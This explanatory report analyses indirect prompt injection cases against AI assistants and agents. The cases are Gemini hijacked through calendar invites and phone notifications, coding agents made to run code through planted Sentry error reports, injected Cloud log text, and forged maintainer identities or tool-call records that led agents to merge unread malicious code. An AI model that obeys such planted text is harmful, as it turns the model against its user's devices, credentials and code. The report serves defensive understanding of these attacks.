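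These reports show that attackers are trying, but not that they are succeeding. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino mentions no assistant that obeyed the instructions. Arntz (2026) points out in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* that hidden text may not reach the model, depending on how the tool extracts and prepares the email.

There is also no evidence that the messages were genuine in the way the Google alert was. The sample from the October campaign came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, and its From and To lines showed the same mailbox, so it looked like internal mail. Mascellino doesn't say whether it had a valid signature or whether the attacker had taken over an account. Even if a public body's server did send it, the attacker used hidden text to deceive the assistant, and nothing suggests that this text was placed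 in a real notice.

Some hidden text in emails targets security software rather than an assistant. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 with hidden text telling AI scanners to rate it as harmless. Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026) reports more than a million phishing emails padded with hidden, innocent text to get them past filters.

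Microsoft (2026) came across a similar case by accident. Its researchers were searching for emails with invisible characters, a known way to hide instructions for AI models, when the number of matches jumped on February 9, 2026. The jump came from a campaign that sent up to 2.37 million such messages a day, and the volume stayed high until mid-May. The messages the researchers sampled contained no instructions to an AI. The senders had put invisible characters inside words such as "funding" so that filters wouldn't recognize the words. Counting every email with invisible characters as an attack on AI assistants would have overstated the number of attacks by millions.

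That campaign also illustrates both problems with judging mail by its domains. The senders used hundreds of throwaway domains and a legitimate marketing platform, ActiveCampaign, whose established authentication and reputation made the mail look more like ordinary marketing. The platform also replaces links with its own tracking addresses, so the link usually didn't match the sender's domain. A rule that compares the two would have flagged most of these emails, along with honest newsletters sent through the same service. (Microsoft's own filters caught over 99% of the messages by other means, such as the reputation of the senders and links.)

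None of the sources reviewed reports an AI agent deceived by a replayed email with a valid signature, and none of the tests above included one. How an agent would have handled the Google subpoena email is therefore unknown. If its mail tool passed on the full To line, the agent could have seen something a hurried person might miss, that the address disguised as "me" wasn't its user's. To catch the deception, it would still have had to treat this mismatch as a warning, even though plenty of legitimate mail has it too.

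## Phone notifications and calendar invitations read by Gemini

In 2025 three researchers in Israel used calendar invitations to make Gemini, Google's AI assistant, switch off lights, start a boiler and open the windows in a Tel Aviv apartment. The invitations were genuine, since Google Calendar created each event and delivered it to the right person, but the sender chose the title and included text meant for the assistant. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, it read the title and later acted on it. Their paper, *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), describes 14 such scenarios, some of which used an email subject or the name of a shared file. The researchers experimented only on their own accounts.

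The attacker needed the victim's email address and a way to get an invitation into the calendar. Google lets users choose whether invitations are added from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond. Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) reports that Andy Wen, who manages security products for Google Workspace, contends that the researchers had changed the default setting. The researchers replied that they had also shown some of the attacks with emails and documents. Calendar settings don't affect those, so the dispute is about how easily a stranger could use an invitation and doesn't change the main finding.

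### From an event title to a window

Gemini consists of a main model, called the orchestrator, and specialized agents for the calendar, mail, home devices and so on. Google had limited what these agents could do to one another. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent passed on only its output, not its working text.

These limits didn't help, because the calendar agent's output includes event titles. A stranger's words therefore reached the orchestrator, the only component allowed to start other agents. Google's rules stopped the text from triggering another agent immediately, but the text stayed in the conversation, where it could still take effect after the user's next remark.

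Google had guarded the user's data but overlooked home devices, according to *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google* (2026), a set of notes on a conference talk by Google's Nicolas Lidzborski. A strange title in a calendar invitation can do little harm if the assistant can only read the calendar, but if the assistant also controls the heating, anyone who can send an invitation may be able to control it too.

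### What the risk scores measure

Nassi and colleagues rated the risk with a method adapted from a car-industry security standard. They scored each scenario's impact by its worst effect on the user's money, daily life, safety or privacy. They scored likelihood by averaging six factors, such as the equipment, expertise and time an attacker would need. They concluded that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk.

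The share is 10 of 14, or 71%, according to the paper's list. Counting video streaming twice, as it has two entries in the paper's table, gives the published figure. More importantly, none of the six factors measures how often the attack works. Almost all the scenarios got the same likelihood score because they all began with a shared item and an everyday question to Gemini, so the ranking mostly reflects impact. An opened window is rated critical because of the threat to privacy, and high on safety because a burglar could climb in.

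The researchers did not demonstrate three of the 14 scenarios themselves. They infer that phishing is possible from their demonstration of spam, cite someone else's experiment for disinformation saved in Gemini's memory, and describe a self-spreading worm as something an attacker could build. The other 11 still show that a stranger's text could control a widely used product.

### Google's first response

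The researchers reported their findings on February 22, 2025. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), published that June, lists five defenses:

- classifiers that look for malicious instructions in emails and files
- reminders to the model, placed around outside content, to keep to the user's task
- removal of suspicious links and outside images
- requests for the user's confirmation before risky actions
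- notices telling users when Google has blocked something

Google was already doing some of this work. Wen told Wired that the research had "accelerated" it, that no malicious hacker had used the flaws, and that real prompt injection attacks were "exceedingly rare". Google called the scenarios theoretical in a June 26 statement that Nassi and colleagues printed, although the attacks had worked on the live product. Google also reported that it had rerun the original attacks, with many variations, and confirmed that its defenses held, but it gave no success rates.

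Nassi and colleagues were also optimistic. They estimated that to get past a combination of five defenses they proposed, an attacker would need AI expertise, a cluster of specialized processors, detailed knowledge of the safeguards and perhaps several months. They based this estimate on judgment rather than testing, and Google's defenses were not the same five. Still, about seven weeks after Google's statement, one of the three authors reported a way around the defenses Google had deployed, which he had found by trial and error with no inside knowledge.

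### Notifications as a source of strangers' text

That author, Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach, had moved from calendar invitations to Android notifications, which Gemini can read aloud and answer. He reported his findings to Google on August 17, 2025, and Google confirmed on November 14 that it had mitigated the problems. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) made the findings public on June 3, so the post describes Gemini as it was before Google changed it more than six months earlier.

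When a WhatsApp message arrives, the real WhatsApp app produces a notification on the phone. The system can verify the app, the time and the account that sent the message, but the text comes from the sender. In a low-battery alert, the system also writes the text, so a program that treats all notifications alike will trust a stranger's message as much as the phone's own warnings.

Notifications have many more possible senders than calendar invitations. Yair lists SMS, WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram and Messenger, and calls the exposure "effectively infinite". The attacker didn't need to install anything on the phone. According to The Hacker News, only Android users were exposed, because Gemini can't read notifications on iPhones or the web.

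The table compares what the two studies reported.

| Effect | Invitations, emails and files | Notifications |
|---|---|---|
| False or abusive replies from Gemini | Shown | Shown |
| False message attributed to a real contact | Not reported | Shown |
| Control of home devices | Shown for windows, boiler and lights | Shown for windows; boiler and lights listed |
| Video call opened on the phone | Shown | Shown, using a local test server |
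| Calendar event deleted | Shown | Not reported |
| Meeting titles or an email subject leaked | Shown | Not reported |
| False fact saved in long-term memory | Did not work | Shown |
| Recurring task created | Did not work | Shown |

The false messages are the most worrying result for ordinary users. In one demonstration, Gemini announced a fake message from a named colleague asking the user to upload work documents to a shared folder. In another version, the attacker didn't know any of the victim's contacts beforehand, which would make it practical to target many people at once.

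The notification here would have shown the true sender, unlike the display-name emails in the previous section, which carried a false name themselves. Gemini introduced the error when it retold the notification. Someone looking at the screen could have noticed, but Yair expects people to use this feature mostly when they aren't holding the phone, for example while driving, and they hear only Gemini's version. One remedy would be for ordinary software to announce each sender from the notification's record, leaving the model to read or summarize only the text.

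The changes to memory were small in themselves. Gemini saved the user's name as "Danny", and in a separate demonstration it set up a daily task to read out recent messages at 8 p.m. They matter because they outlast the conversation. Gemini's memory belongs to the account, so a false fact that arrived by text message could influence answers on the user's computer weeks later, when nobody would connect the two. SafeBreach presents this spread to other devices as a consequence of how the memory works and doesn't describe a test of it. (Some defenses for stored memory keep a record of where each item came from.)

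According to The Hacker News, there is no evidence that anyone used the technique outside the research. Its reliability is also hard to judge, because Yair offers video demonstrations and phrases such as "worked flawlessly" but doesn't say how many times he tried it. The only rate he gives is for the older method from the calendar study, which Gemini refused every time, so Google's first fixes had worked against the attack they were built for. He doesn't say how many times he tried that method either.

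### What a spoken "yes" proves

To control devices and change memory, Yair had to get past the safeguards Google had added after the calendar study. Gemini treated a user's spoken "yes" as consent to an action the user had not understood.

The "yes" was genuine too. The user said it aloud, through the channel with the most authority over the assistant, so it would have passed both voice recognition and a rule that Gemini may act only on what its user says. But the meaning of a "yes" depends on the question. If a model generates the question just after processing a stranger's message, the stranger may have influenced what the user is agreeing to, so the answer deserves no more trust than the question.

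A user can reread a written confirmation before answering it. In Google's example, a user asks the Gemini app to delete Saturday's events, and the app lists the three events before asking for approval, so the user can compare the list with the request. A driver hears a spoken question once and answers from memory, and a quick "yes" is the natural reply in conversation. Yair points out that Gemini opens the microphone after asking a question, which encourages an answer.

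Speech may also be the user's only check on the assistant. According to Google's *How your Gemini mobile app can help when your phone is locked*, Gemini can read and answer messages in notifications and control most smart devices while the phone is locked. This helps users whose hands are full, but it also means that Gemini can read text from outsiders and control devices in the home during a single conversation, without anyone looking at a screen.

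In a safer design, software outside the model would write the confirmation question, stating the exact action it is about to carry out. The user would have to name the action ("open the living room window") instead of just agreeing. For actions that are hard to undo, the assistant could wait until the user looks at the phone. Each of these checks slows the assistant down, and people who have to say "turn on the hall light" twice will soon stop using it for lights. It would make sense to reserve the stricter checks for locks, windows, memory and anything that sends data out.

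Google already moves some decisions to the screen in a newer feature that lets Gemini operate Android apps. According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, the assistant may pause and have the user take over to enter a password or complete a transaction. Google warns that these safeguards don't guarantee protection and says the most important precaution is to monitor the task, which a driver can't do.

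More confirmations would not necessarily help. Lidzborski warned in his talk that people check requests at first and then become "approval bots", a problem that also affects coding agents. Asking less often may keep users attentive, but even an attentive user can't refuse an action that the question doesn't make clear. No confirmation would have stopped the false message from a colleague, because Gemini took no action that needed approval. The person who heard the message would have done the damage by uploading the documents.

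### The classifier and the design

Google responded in November 2025 with an improved content classifier. It runs on Google's servers, so it protected users without an app update. According to Google's help page on malicious content, when Gemini in Workspace detects a suspicious item, it warns the user and leaves out either that item or the whole answer.

A classifier has more evidence here than it had with the library notice, which contained no instruction. Ordinary messages rarely tell an assistant to misreport their sender or operate a window, so a classifier can learn to recognize many that do. It can't do much about a plain lie, such as a stranger texting that a meeting has moved.

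SafeBreach attributes the problem to the underlying design. It argues that as long as one model takes in the system's instructions and outside content together, an attacker only has to look legitimate enough to get past the safeguards. The later attacks support this view. After Google fixed the first set of attacks and tested the fixes, a single researcher restored most of the effects through a different kind of message. But this shows only that one set of defenses failed. SafeBreach didn't test a different design, and its post reports that Google confirmed the fix but doesn't report a retest by SafeBreach. The company also sells attack simulations, so it has an interest in the view that defenses need constant testing.

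Google's own evidence partly supports the criticism. Google DeepMind tested the defenses of Gemini 2.0, an earlier model, against attackers who kept adjusting their methods. The adjustments made attacks more successful in 16 of 24 cases, SecurityWeek reports. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks generated in a similar way. A filter that stops every known attack may therefore be weaker than it looks, because attackers can study it and adapt.

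Some people at Google hold a view close to SafeBreach's. In his March 2026 talk, Lidzborski described filtering as a cat-and-mouse game that defenders can't win. He recommended tracking where data came from and using ordinary code to restrict what an agent may do after reading it. For example, he suggested blocking requests to outside websites once the agent has opened a user's Workspace data. The notes on the talk, which come from an attendee's transcript and the slides, don't establish how much of this Gemini already does.

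Nassi and colleagues had proposed a rule of this kind for memory, but they describe it in two ways. In one passage, the assistant asks the user before carrying out an operation that involves outside data. In another, it may not update its saved memory at all after using a tool that brings in such data. Asking for confirmation protects the user only if an attacker cannot obtain it, and in the notification study Yair got a "yes". An outright ban would have stopped Gemini from saving "Danny" after reading the stranger's message, whatever the user replied. But under that ban, a user who hears that a friend has moved could not tell Gemini to remember the new address in the same conversation.

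They also suggested running a request twice, with and without the outside data, and alerting the user if the outcomes differ. For notifications, the comparison would have to look at Gemini's actions rather than its wording, because reading out a new message should change what Gemini says but should not make it open a window.

The classifier was a reasonable emergency fix that Google could deploy faster than a redesign. It would be a poor choice as the only barrier between a stranger's text and a door lock, because one missed message could unlock the door. Fixed rules are better suited to protecting the lock, but they can't catch a false message that only misleads the listener. An assistant that reads messages aloud therefore needs both fixed rules and a classifier.

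### Changes since the fix

In Google's later account of its defenses, *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". His team collects new attacks, generates variations on them, and retrains its classifiers and Gemini on the results. A central policy system also applies fixed rules about confirmation, links and which tools may follow one another. Google can change those rules quickly, without retraining a model.

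Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often, but he doesn't give the rates. His only figure, a 75% increase, is for the generation of synthetic training data. He also doesn't say whether Google changed the way Gemini matches a spoken "yes" to an action, a problem from the notification study that a better filter doesn't fix.

Google is adding further safeguards to Android against prompt injection when Gemini acts on a user's behalf, according to its *Android's Agentic Future*. A planned activity history will show which assistants were active in the last 24 hours and which apps they used. This could help a user discover an unwanted action afterward, though a false message read aloud would look like normal use in the history. Moon (2026) reported another measure based on content in October, in *Android will use Gemini to warn you about scammy messages*. Android will use Gemini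 to warn people about messages from scammers.

Gemini can still read notifications. Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities* explains how to have it read, summarize and answer messages, and how to withdraw its access. A user can disconnect the Utilities app, which also removes other phone controls, or turn off only the permission to read notifications. Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini* suggests a third option, hiding message previews, so that Gemini receives the phone's report that a message has arrived but not the text the sender wrote.

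## Planted error reports and coding agents (Sentry, June 2026)

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how a stranger can use an error report to make a coding agent run the stranger's code on a developer's computer. The reports reached the agents through Sentry, a popular service for tracking errors in websites and apps, and nobody had to break into Sentry to send them. Tenet, which sells security for AI agents, calls the technique "agentjacking". Developers can't hide error reports from the agent the way phone users can hide message previews from Gemini, because the agent needs the reports to fix the errors.

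### Why anyone can send Sentry a report

Developers can't see what goes wrong on their visitors' screens, so Sentry's customers build a small piece of its software into their site or app. When an error occurs, this software sends Sentry a report with the error message, where in the code it occurred and other details. The developers later work through these reports. Sentry says more than 4 million developers and 140,000 organizations use it, including GitHub and Anthropic.

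To send each report to the right project, the software contains a Data Source Name (DSN), an address that includes a key. On a website, the key can't be kept secret because it is in code that every visitor's browser downloads. Requiring a login would lose reports from visitors without an account. Sentry's *Data Source Name (DSN)* explains that a DSN is safe to publish because it lets people submit reports but not read any. DSNs also used to have a secret part, which Sentry is phasing out.

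The same page says that anyone can abuse a DSN to send a customer "any information they want", but calls this rare. Sentry's help page *My DSN key is publicly visible is this a security vulnerability* answers no. That was reasonable while only people read the reports, because a false report could do little more than waste a developer's time. Tech Jacks Solutions points out that this stops being true once coding agents read the reports too.

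Sentry isn't unusual in this. Cloudflare and Datadog also use public keys for incoming reports, according to TechSpective (2026), which interviewed Tenet's Barak Sternberg.

### How a stranger's text becomes part of Sentry's reply

Sentry runs an MCP server through which agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex can read the reports. When a developer asks an agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent requests them from the server, looks for their causes in the code and tries to fix them.

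Three design choices, each sensible on its own, together let a stranger write part of a reply that the agent gets from an authenticated tool. Sentry accepts reports from anyone, because the errors happen on strangers' devices. It keeps the error text unchanged, because nobody can predict what message a failing program will produce, and an odd phrase may be the best clue. The MCP server passes that text to the agent along with Sentry's own headings and guidance, because the agent can use both.

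In Tenet's test, the planted report included a false "Resolution" section, formatted like Sentry's own advice, that recommended running a certain program. The reply was genuine in that Sentry's server produced it, nobody altered it, and it went to the right customer, but a stranger had written the advice. Like the library notice, it presented an outsider's words under a trusted name, and here those words also imitated the structure of the text around them.

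A coding agent can often install and run software with all of the developer's permissions, so the consequences are worse than in the library example, where Maria's agent could only move a trip. According to Tenet, one planted report could expose cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private code repositories to an attacker.

### What Tenet's numbers count

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
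|---|---|---|
| 2,388 organizations | Those with a valid public key that would accept a planted report | How many let an agent read their reports |
| More than 100 | Agents, or organizations whose agents, acted on a planted report | How many Tenet tried |
| About 85% | Successful attempts across Claude Code, Cursor and Codex | The number of attempts and the rate for each agent |

Sentry intends the keys to be public, so the number of organizations Tenet found with a visible key, 2,388, depends mostly on how widely it searched. That is less than 2% of the organizations that use Sentry, and the real number is probably far higher. But an organization is at risk from this attack only if it also connects an agent to its error reports.

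It isn't clear which attempts Tenet's success rate covers. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* says that Tenet confirmed the attack against more than 100 real-world targets and had an 85% success rate. If Tenet tried about 100 targets, about 85 agents ran the program. But Hackread's *Agentjacking* says that agents at more than 100 organizations ran it, which would mean roughly 120 attempts or more. The rate can't cover all 2,388 organizations, because 100 is only about 4% of them. The 85% is probably the share of agents that ran the program after reading a planted report, so it doesn't measure the chance that an attack on a randomly chosen company would succeed.

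Hackread says the validation period ended on June 17, but Infosecurity Magazine had already published the same totals on June 11. Daniel Vaughan's *Agentjacking* (2026) goes further than either and says the attack exposed credentials at more than 100 organizations. Hackread says the agents ran a test program that Tenet had written, which showed that a malicious program could have reached credentials.

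Tenet's tests covered Windows, macOS and automated cloud pipelines, according to Hackread. Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog, adds containers and describes a Codex agent working in a sandbox inside a build pipeline, which automatically tests software and prepares it for release. Restrictions on the agent's network access didn't keep the planted text out, because it arrived with data the agent had to read. Infosecurity Magazine gives one combined rate for the three agents, so readers can't tell whether any of them resisted better than the others, and it doesn't name the underlying models.

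Sentry says its MCP service is mainly for "human-in-the-loop coding agents", meaning agents that work with a person involved. According to Propelex's *Every Step Was Authorized* (2026), another vendor's account, the attempts that failed were those in which the agent asked for confirmation. An automated pipeline may have no person available to give it.

Accounts also differ on whether the organizations had agreed to take part. Propelex calls them "consenting". Tenet's own summary mentions "controlled testing" and "breaching nothing", but not consent. Infosecurity Magazine refers to "real-world targets", which suggests live companies, and Hackread says one was a Fortune 100 technology company worth about $250 billion. Tenet's word "controlled" may refer only to the test program, which Hackread calls a controlled package.

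Tenet got its own code to run on other companies' machines. If the companies had not consented, many of them would consider this an intrusion, even if the code was harmless. Consent would remove that objection, but the companies may then have prepared for the test, which would make the result weaker evidence about ordinary use.

It is also unclear whether criminals have used the technique, according to CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack*.

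### Telling agents to distrust the data

Tenet told the agents in their system prompts to treat tool output as untrusted, but they still ran the program. According to TechSpective, Sternberg's explanation is that the agent treats the planted fix as the result of its own investigation rather than as outside input, so it never applies the warning.

The result is good evidence that a warning can't be relied on. It doesn't show that a warning makes no difference, because the published success rate isn't broken down by whether the agent had one. In Litvak's phishing tests, the wording of the system prompt greatly affected what GPT-4o-mini let through. Tenet apparently thinks a warning is still worth having. It released a free tool, Agent-JackStop, to harden Cursor and Claude Code against planted instructions, and Forkast reports that the tool's settings also tell the agent to distrust such data.

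Sternberg's explanation is plausible, but a simpler one is that the instruction is hard to follow, because almost everything useful in an error report is untrusted data from outside. A developer who asks an agent to fix the reported error and also to ignore untrusted data has given it conflicting orders, and it has to guess which parts of the report it may use. A narrower instruction would let the agent use the report to find the fault, but never treat a recommendation in the report as a reason to run a program. This would make clear what authority the report has, although a model could still break the rule.

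Neither a developer nor an agent can tell from a report alone whether a real crash produced it, although Tenet also argues that a developer can verify this and an agent can't. A coding agent usually has the source code too, so it can check whether the function that supposedly failed exists and whether the project already uses the recommended program. A report that passes both checks could still be fake, but if it fails either one, the agent has a good reason to ask the developer.

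### Whether every step was authorized

Tenet says security software missed the attack because every step was authorized. Sentry's key lets anyone submit a report, the developer has let the agent read the reports, and the agent is allowed to install and run software. Firewalls and anti-malware programs look for unauthorized behavior, and they would find none here. Tenet calls this the "Authorized Intent Chain".

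That is right about permissions but wrong about intent, because the developer authorized the agent to fix an error, not to run whatever a stranger suggested. Sentry also describes sending made-up reports as abuse, even though its servers accept them. None of the permission checks tested whether the source of the advice had any authority to give it. Someone who submits an error report is entitled, at most, to tell the developers that something went wrong.

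The title of Tenet's post also says that "nothing catches it", which is too strong. Hackread says more cautiously that traditional tools may struggle. If Propelex is right about the failed attempts, asking for confirmation caught some of them. A company can also restrict which packages its machines may install and which servers they may contact, and neither limit depends on recognizing a false report. Tenet concludes that the agent's runtime is the only place left to stop the attack. This may be good advice, but Tenet sells agent security and stands to gain from it.

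### Sentry's reply

Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on June 3, 2026. Sentry's leadership acknowledged it the same day, according to Hyrax, but declined to fix the root cause. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* quotes the reason as "technically not defensible". The phrase comes from Tenet's account of the exchange, without any further explanation Sentry may have given.

Sentry added a filter that blocks one string from Tenet's test. Forkast reports that it was in place by June 12. The filter stops copies of that test, but not false advice that is worded differently.

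Sentry has a strong case on incoming reports. It can't require a login, and it can't reliably tell a made-up crash from a real one, because both come from unknown devices. Even a real report may contain a stranger's words, such as something a visitor typed just before the page failed. Sentry lets customers block senders' network addresses or replace their key, which may help against a flood of junk. But customers would have no reason to do either after a single well-made report until it was too late, and the new key would be as public as the old one.

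Sentry's case is weaker for the MCP server, which it also runs. The server assembles each reply, so it can track which text came from the report and which came from Sentry. It could return the two in separate fields, remove formatting that resembles Sentry's headings, or leave out details that agents seldom need. Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane* documents another company's connector to Sentry that already omits information about the user and the request, though it passes on the report's tags word for word. These changes would not reveal that a report is false, but they would make a stranger's advice look less like Sentry's.

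The general risk was known before June. Glama's *Security*, a copy of the security notes for Sentry's MCP server, names prompt injection and lists checks on what goes into the tools. Those checks cover the requests an agent sends to Sentry, but the planted text comes back in Sentry's reply. On March 13, 2026, the security company Snyk (2026) gave a Sentry add-on for agents a medium risk rating in an automated audit. Snyk warned that the add-on's tools read text from outsiders and use it to drive further actions.

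Sentry's documentation still described abuse of the keys as rare after Tenet's disclosure. As of October 2026, its introduction to the MCP server didn't warn developers that strangers may have written the text of a report. Tech Jacks Solutions reported in June that none of the companies that make the agents had shipped a fix.

### Planted text in Google Cloud logs

Planted text in monitoring data had already misled an AI assistant before Tenet presented agentjacking as a new class of attack. *The Trifecta* (2025), published about eight months earlier by Tenable, another security company, describes how researchers misled Gemini Cloud Assist this way. The assistant helps Google Cloud customers understand their logs.

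When a browser requests a page, it sends a short description of itself, which the server usually logs. Visitors can change this description freely. Tenable's researchers put text for Gemini in this description and sent the request to a mock victim service they had set up. They then posed as the customer and asked Gemini about the log entry. Its summary included the attacker's message, with a phishing link.

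The log accurately recorded what the visitor had sent. As in the Sentry case, the text imitated the structure around it, so Gemini didn't read it as part of the entry. Cloud Assist also hid the details of the prompt unless the customer expanded them, so most customers would not have noticed where the link came from.

Tenable demonstrated the attack but gives no success rate. It also describes a more serious version, in which Gemini would gather sensitive information about the customer's cloud systems and put it into a link, but says only that this "should be possible". *Read Between The Logs*, Tenable's conference talk on the research, compared Gemini with Microsoft's Azure Copilot and found that Copilot didn't yet seem mature enough to be susceptible, so an assistant's exposure can grow as it becomes more useful.

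Google responded by no longer displaying clickable links in log summaries. This prevents accidental clicks but doesn't by itself keep a stranger's text from influencing the summary. Google could make the change alone because it ran the logging service, the assistant and the page where the customer read the answer. With Sentry, one company collects the reports, another makes the agent, and the customer decides what the agent can access. The harm in the Sentry case also didn't depend on a click, because the agent ran the program itself.

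### Who is best placed to fix it

Sternberg compares the situation to the early days of cloud computing, when providers and customers took years to settle who was responsible for which security tasks. He thinks Anthropic doesn't know enough about each company's business to secure every session, and that Sentry can't see what an agent does with its data. He accepts that Sentry can't simply patch the problem, but doesn't think this excuses anyone.

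Reports of Sentry's position differ. Vaughan says it left fixing the root problem to model vendors and agent developers, while CPO Magazine says it pointed to middleware, the software that sits between two systems. If CPO Magazine is right, part of the fix falls to Sentry, because it describes its MCP server as middleware. Sentry also encourages developers to use agents on its error data by advertising Autofix, a feature that finds the cause of an error and generates a fix with Claude Code, Cursor or Sentry's own agent.

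The agent's maker is best placed to make the most important change, because the damage occurs when the agent runs a command. A fix there would also cover support tickets, documentation and GitHub issues, which The Next Web notes carry the same risk (researchers have since tested false comments from maintainers on GitHub). One possible rule would require the agent to get approval before running any program it learned about from a tool output. To enforce it, the software around the agent would have to record where the suggestion came from, which is the purpose of data-flow tracking.

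Sternberg objects that only someone who knows the business can tell a legitimate new package from a malicious one, and that agents rewarded for speed will tend to go ahead. But the agent's maker can require approval for a package without judging whether it is legitimate. When asked for approval, the developer could be told that the suggestion came from the text of an error report, which anyone could have written. This would interrupt developers more often, which could turn them into the "approval bots" that Lidzborski warned about.

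Sentry's part is to stop a stranger's text from passing as its own guidance, which is a smaller and probably cheaper fix. Customers can act without waiting for either company. Sternberg advises them to map where their agents work and how much of the data comes from outside, and to look first at the tools that read public data. They can also limit what a hijacked agent could steal, since an agent investigating a website error rarely needs credentials for the company's cloud.

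## False author details inside real tool outputs (July 2026)

In July 2026, Choi and colleagues showed that a stranger can get a coding agent to run his command even when a developer has told it to follow only fixes suggested by a project's maintainer. That instruction is a sensible guard against planted advice on GitHub, where developers share code and discuss its faults, because the site records who wrote each comment. But the stranger can write text in his own comment that the agent mistakes for a separate comment from the maintainer. Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection. GitHub still records the author correctly, and its reply to the agent is genuine. The false advice in the Sentry reports also imitated the text around it, but in this attack the false detail is the author's identity, which the agent was told to check.

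### What counts as trusted data

Choi and colleagues divide the data an agent collects into trusted and untrusted. Trusted data is what the tool or the agent generates by its own logic, such as a comment's author, a web page's address or the record of which tools the agent has called. Untrusted data is anything an outsider can control, directly or indirectly, such as the text of the comment. A single tool reply usually contains both, and the agent relies on the trusted data to decide how to handle the untrusted data.

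"Trusted" here refers to who set a value, not whether the value is reliable in every respect. GitHub can confirm that a certain account posted a comment, but the account's owner chose its name. Email is less clear-cut because the paper counts the sender field as trusted, yet the display-name tests showed that a sender line can include a name the sender made up.

The division also depends on what information the tool has. A mail tool treats the whole body of Google's security alert as untrusted, including the sentences Google wrote, because it can't separate them from the attacker's app name.

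### The two formulas

The paper expresses the difference from ordinary prompt injection in two formulas. In slightly simplified notation, I stands for the instructions from the developer and the user, T for trusted data, U for untrusted data, and A for the attacker's text. LLM(…) is the model's output for a given input, U ∥ A means that A is embedded in U, and ≈ means that two outputs are almost the same.

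In ordinary instruction injection:

LLM(I, (T, U ∥ A)) ≈ LLM(**I ∥ A**, (T, U))

In agent data injection:

LLM(I, (T, U ∥ A)) ≈ LLM(I, (**T ∥ A**, U))

The left sides of the two formulas are identical because in both cases the attacker can write only in the untrusted data. In the first formula, the model responds as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions, and in the second, as if the tool itself had supplied the text. The formulas define a successful attack but don't measure how often attacks succeed.

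### Why a model misreads a boundary

An ordinary program uses fixed rules to find the boundaries between records and fields. If a comment contains the punctuation that marks these boundaries, the tool can add a marker so that the program treats the punctuation as plain text. This is called escaping. Older attacks on databases and websites work only if the attacker's characters exactly match the real boundary marks, so escaping a few known characters stops them.

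A language model doesn't apply such rules. It infers the structure of the whole reply from patterns in the text, so it may treat a passage that looks enough like a new record as one, even when the tool has escaped it correctly. Choi and colleagues tested this by imitating the boundaries with marks that a strict program would reject. With GPT-5.2 and data in JSON, a common format for structured data, every variant succeeded between 35.8% and 43.3% of the time. Across all the models, imitations of a complete record worked much more often than loose fragments, so the overall shape of a record seems to matter more than any single mark.

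*Agent Data Injection*, an analysis by the Vietnamese IT company FPT IS, concludes that the model "misunderstands nothing" because the structure was already forged when the model received it. That is wrong for JSON, where the structure was intact and a conventional program would have read it correctly. It is closer to the truth for web pages, where a false entry can look exactly like a real one because the agents' page readers don't escape text that imitates their own labels.

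### A purchase, a command and a merge

The researchers tried the attack on three web agents: Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity (a coding agent that can also browse) and the open-source Nanobrowser. Each has software that turns a web page into a simplified list of its buttons and text, with an identifier for every item. To click an item, the model gives its identifier, and the software finds the match on the page. In the demonstration, a user asked for a summary of the product reviews on a shopping page. One review contained a fake entry that looked like a "read more" button. The model tried to click it, but the entry's identifier belonged to the real purchase button, so the agent bought the product.

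The maintainer demonstration worked on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. These agents checked the author and, in the same situation, generally refused a command from an unknown commenter. They were more careful than the email agent that sent "Dan" his credentials without comparing addresses, but their check failed because they read the author's name from the wrong place.

The same three coding agents also approved code they had never read. An outsider proposed a change to a project (a pull request), and the user asked the agent to review it and merge it if it was good. The description of the change contained a false record of the agent fetching the code, with harmless code as the result. The agent reviewed that harmless code and merged the real code, which was malicious. This version of the attack gives an attacker the most freedom, because a false record of past tool calls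 can contain any result, such as a price comparison or a passed security check.

Assistants connected to email and chat made simpler mistakes of the same kind. ChatGPT and Claude each attributed an email to someone who hadn't sent it. Claude Code, connected to a Slack workspace, attributed an ordinary member's message to the channel's administrator.

Choi and colleagues confirmed that each attack worked on the real products, but they don't report how many attempts it took, so it's unclear how reliable the attacks are. The attacker also has to know how an agent lays out its data. This is a weak obstacle, since the researchers recovered the layout for every product they targeted, including some where it exists only on the company's servers.

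### Why approval prompts did not help

By default, all three coding agents asked the user before running a command, and Claude in Chrome asked before clicking. The attacks still worked, for a different reason in each case.

Claude in Chrome's prompt showed a planned click on the site but not the button or the reason, so even an attentive user could not have distinguished the purchase from a harmless click.

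Before running the command, Claude Code showed it in full, with a note that the maintainer had suggested it. A cautious developer could have opened the GitHub page in a browser and seen who wrote the comment. The note made that less likely, because the model had written it from the same misreading that produced the command. This limits a remedy suggested for Maria's agent in the library example, which was to tell her where its information came from. An agent that is mistaken about the source will tell her the wrong source. The author's name in the prompt would be a useful check only if software outside the model filled it in from GitHub's record.

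The merge prompt accurately named the pull request that the agent was about to merge, but left out that the agent had never fetched the code. A list of the tool calls that the software had logged would have revealed the omission. Choi and colleagues point out that a developer could also recheck the change by hand, but that defeats the purpose of having an agent review it.

These prompts clearly gave users poor information. The researchers expect that users would probably approve them, but they didn't test this, so the approval rate is unknown.

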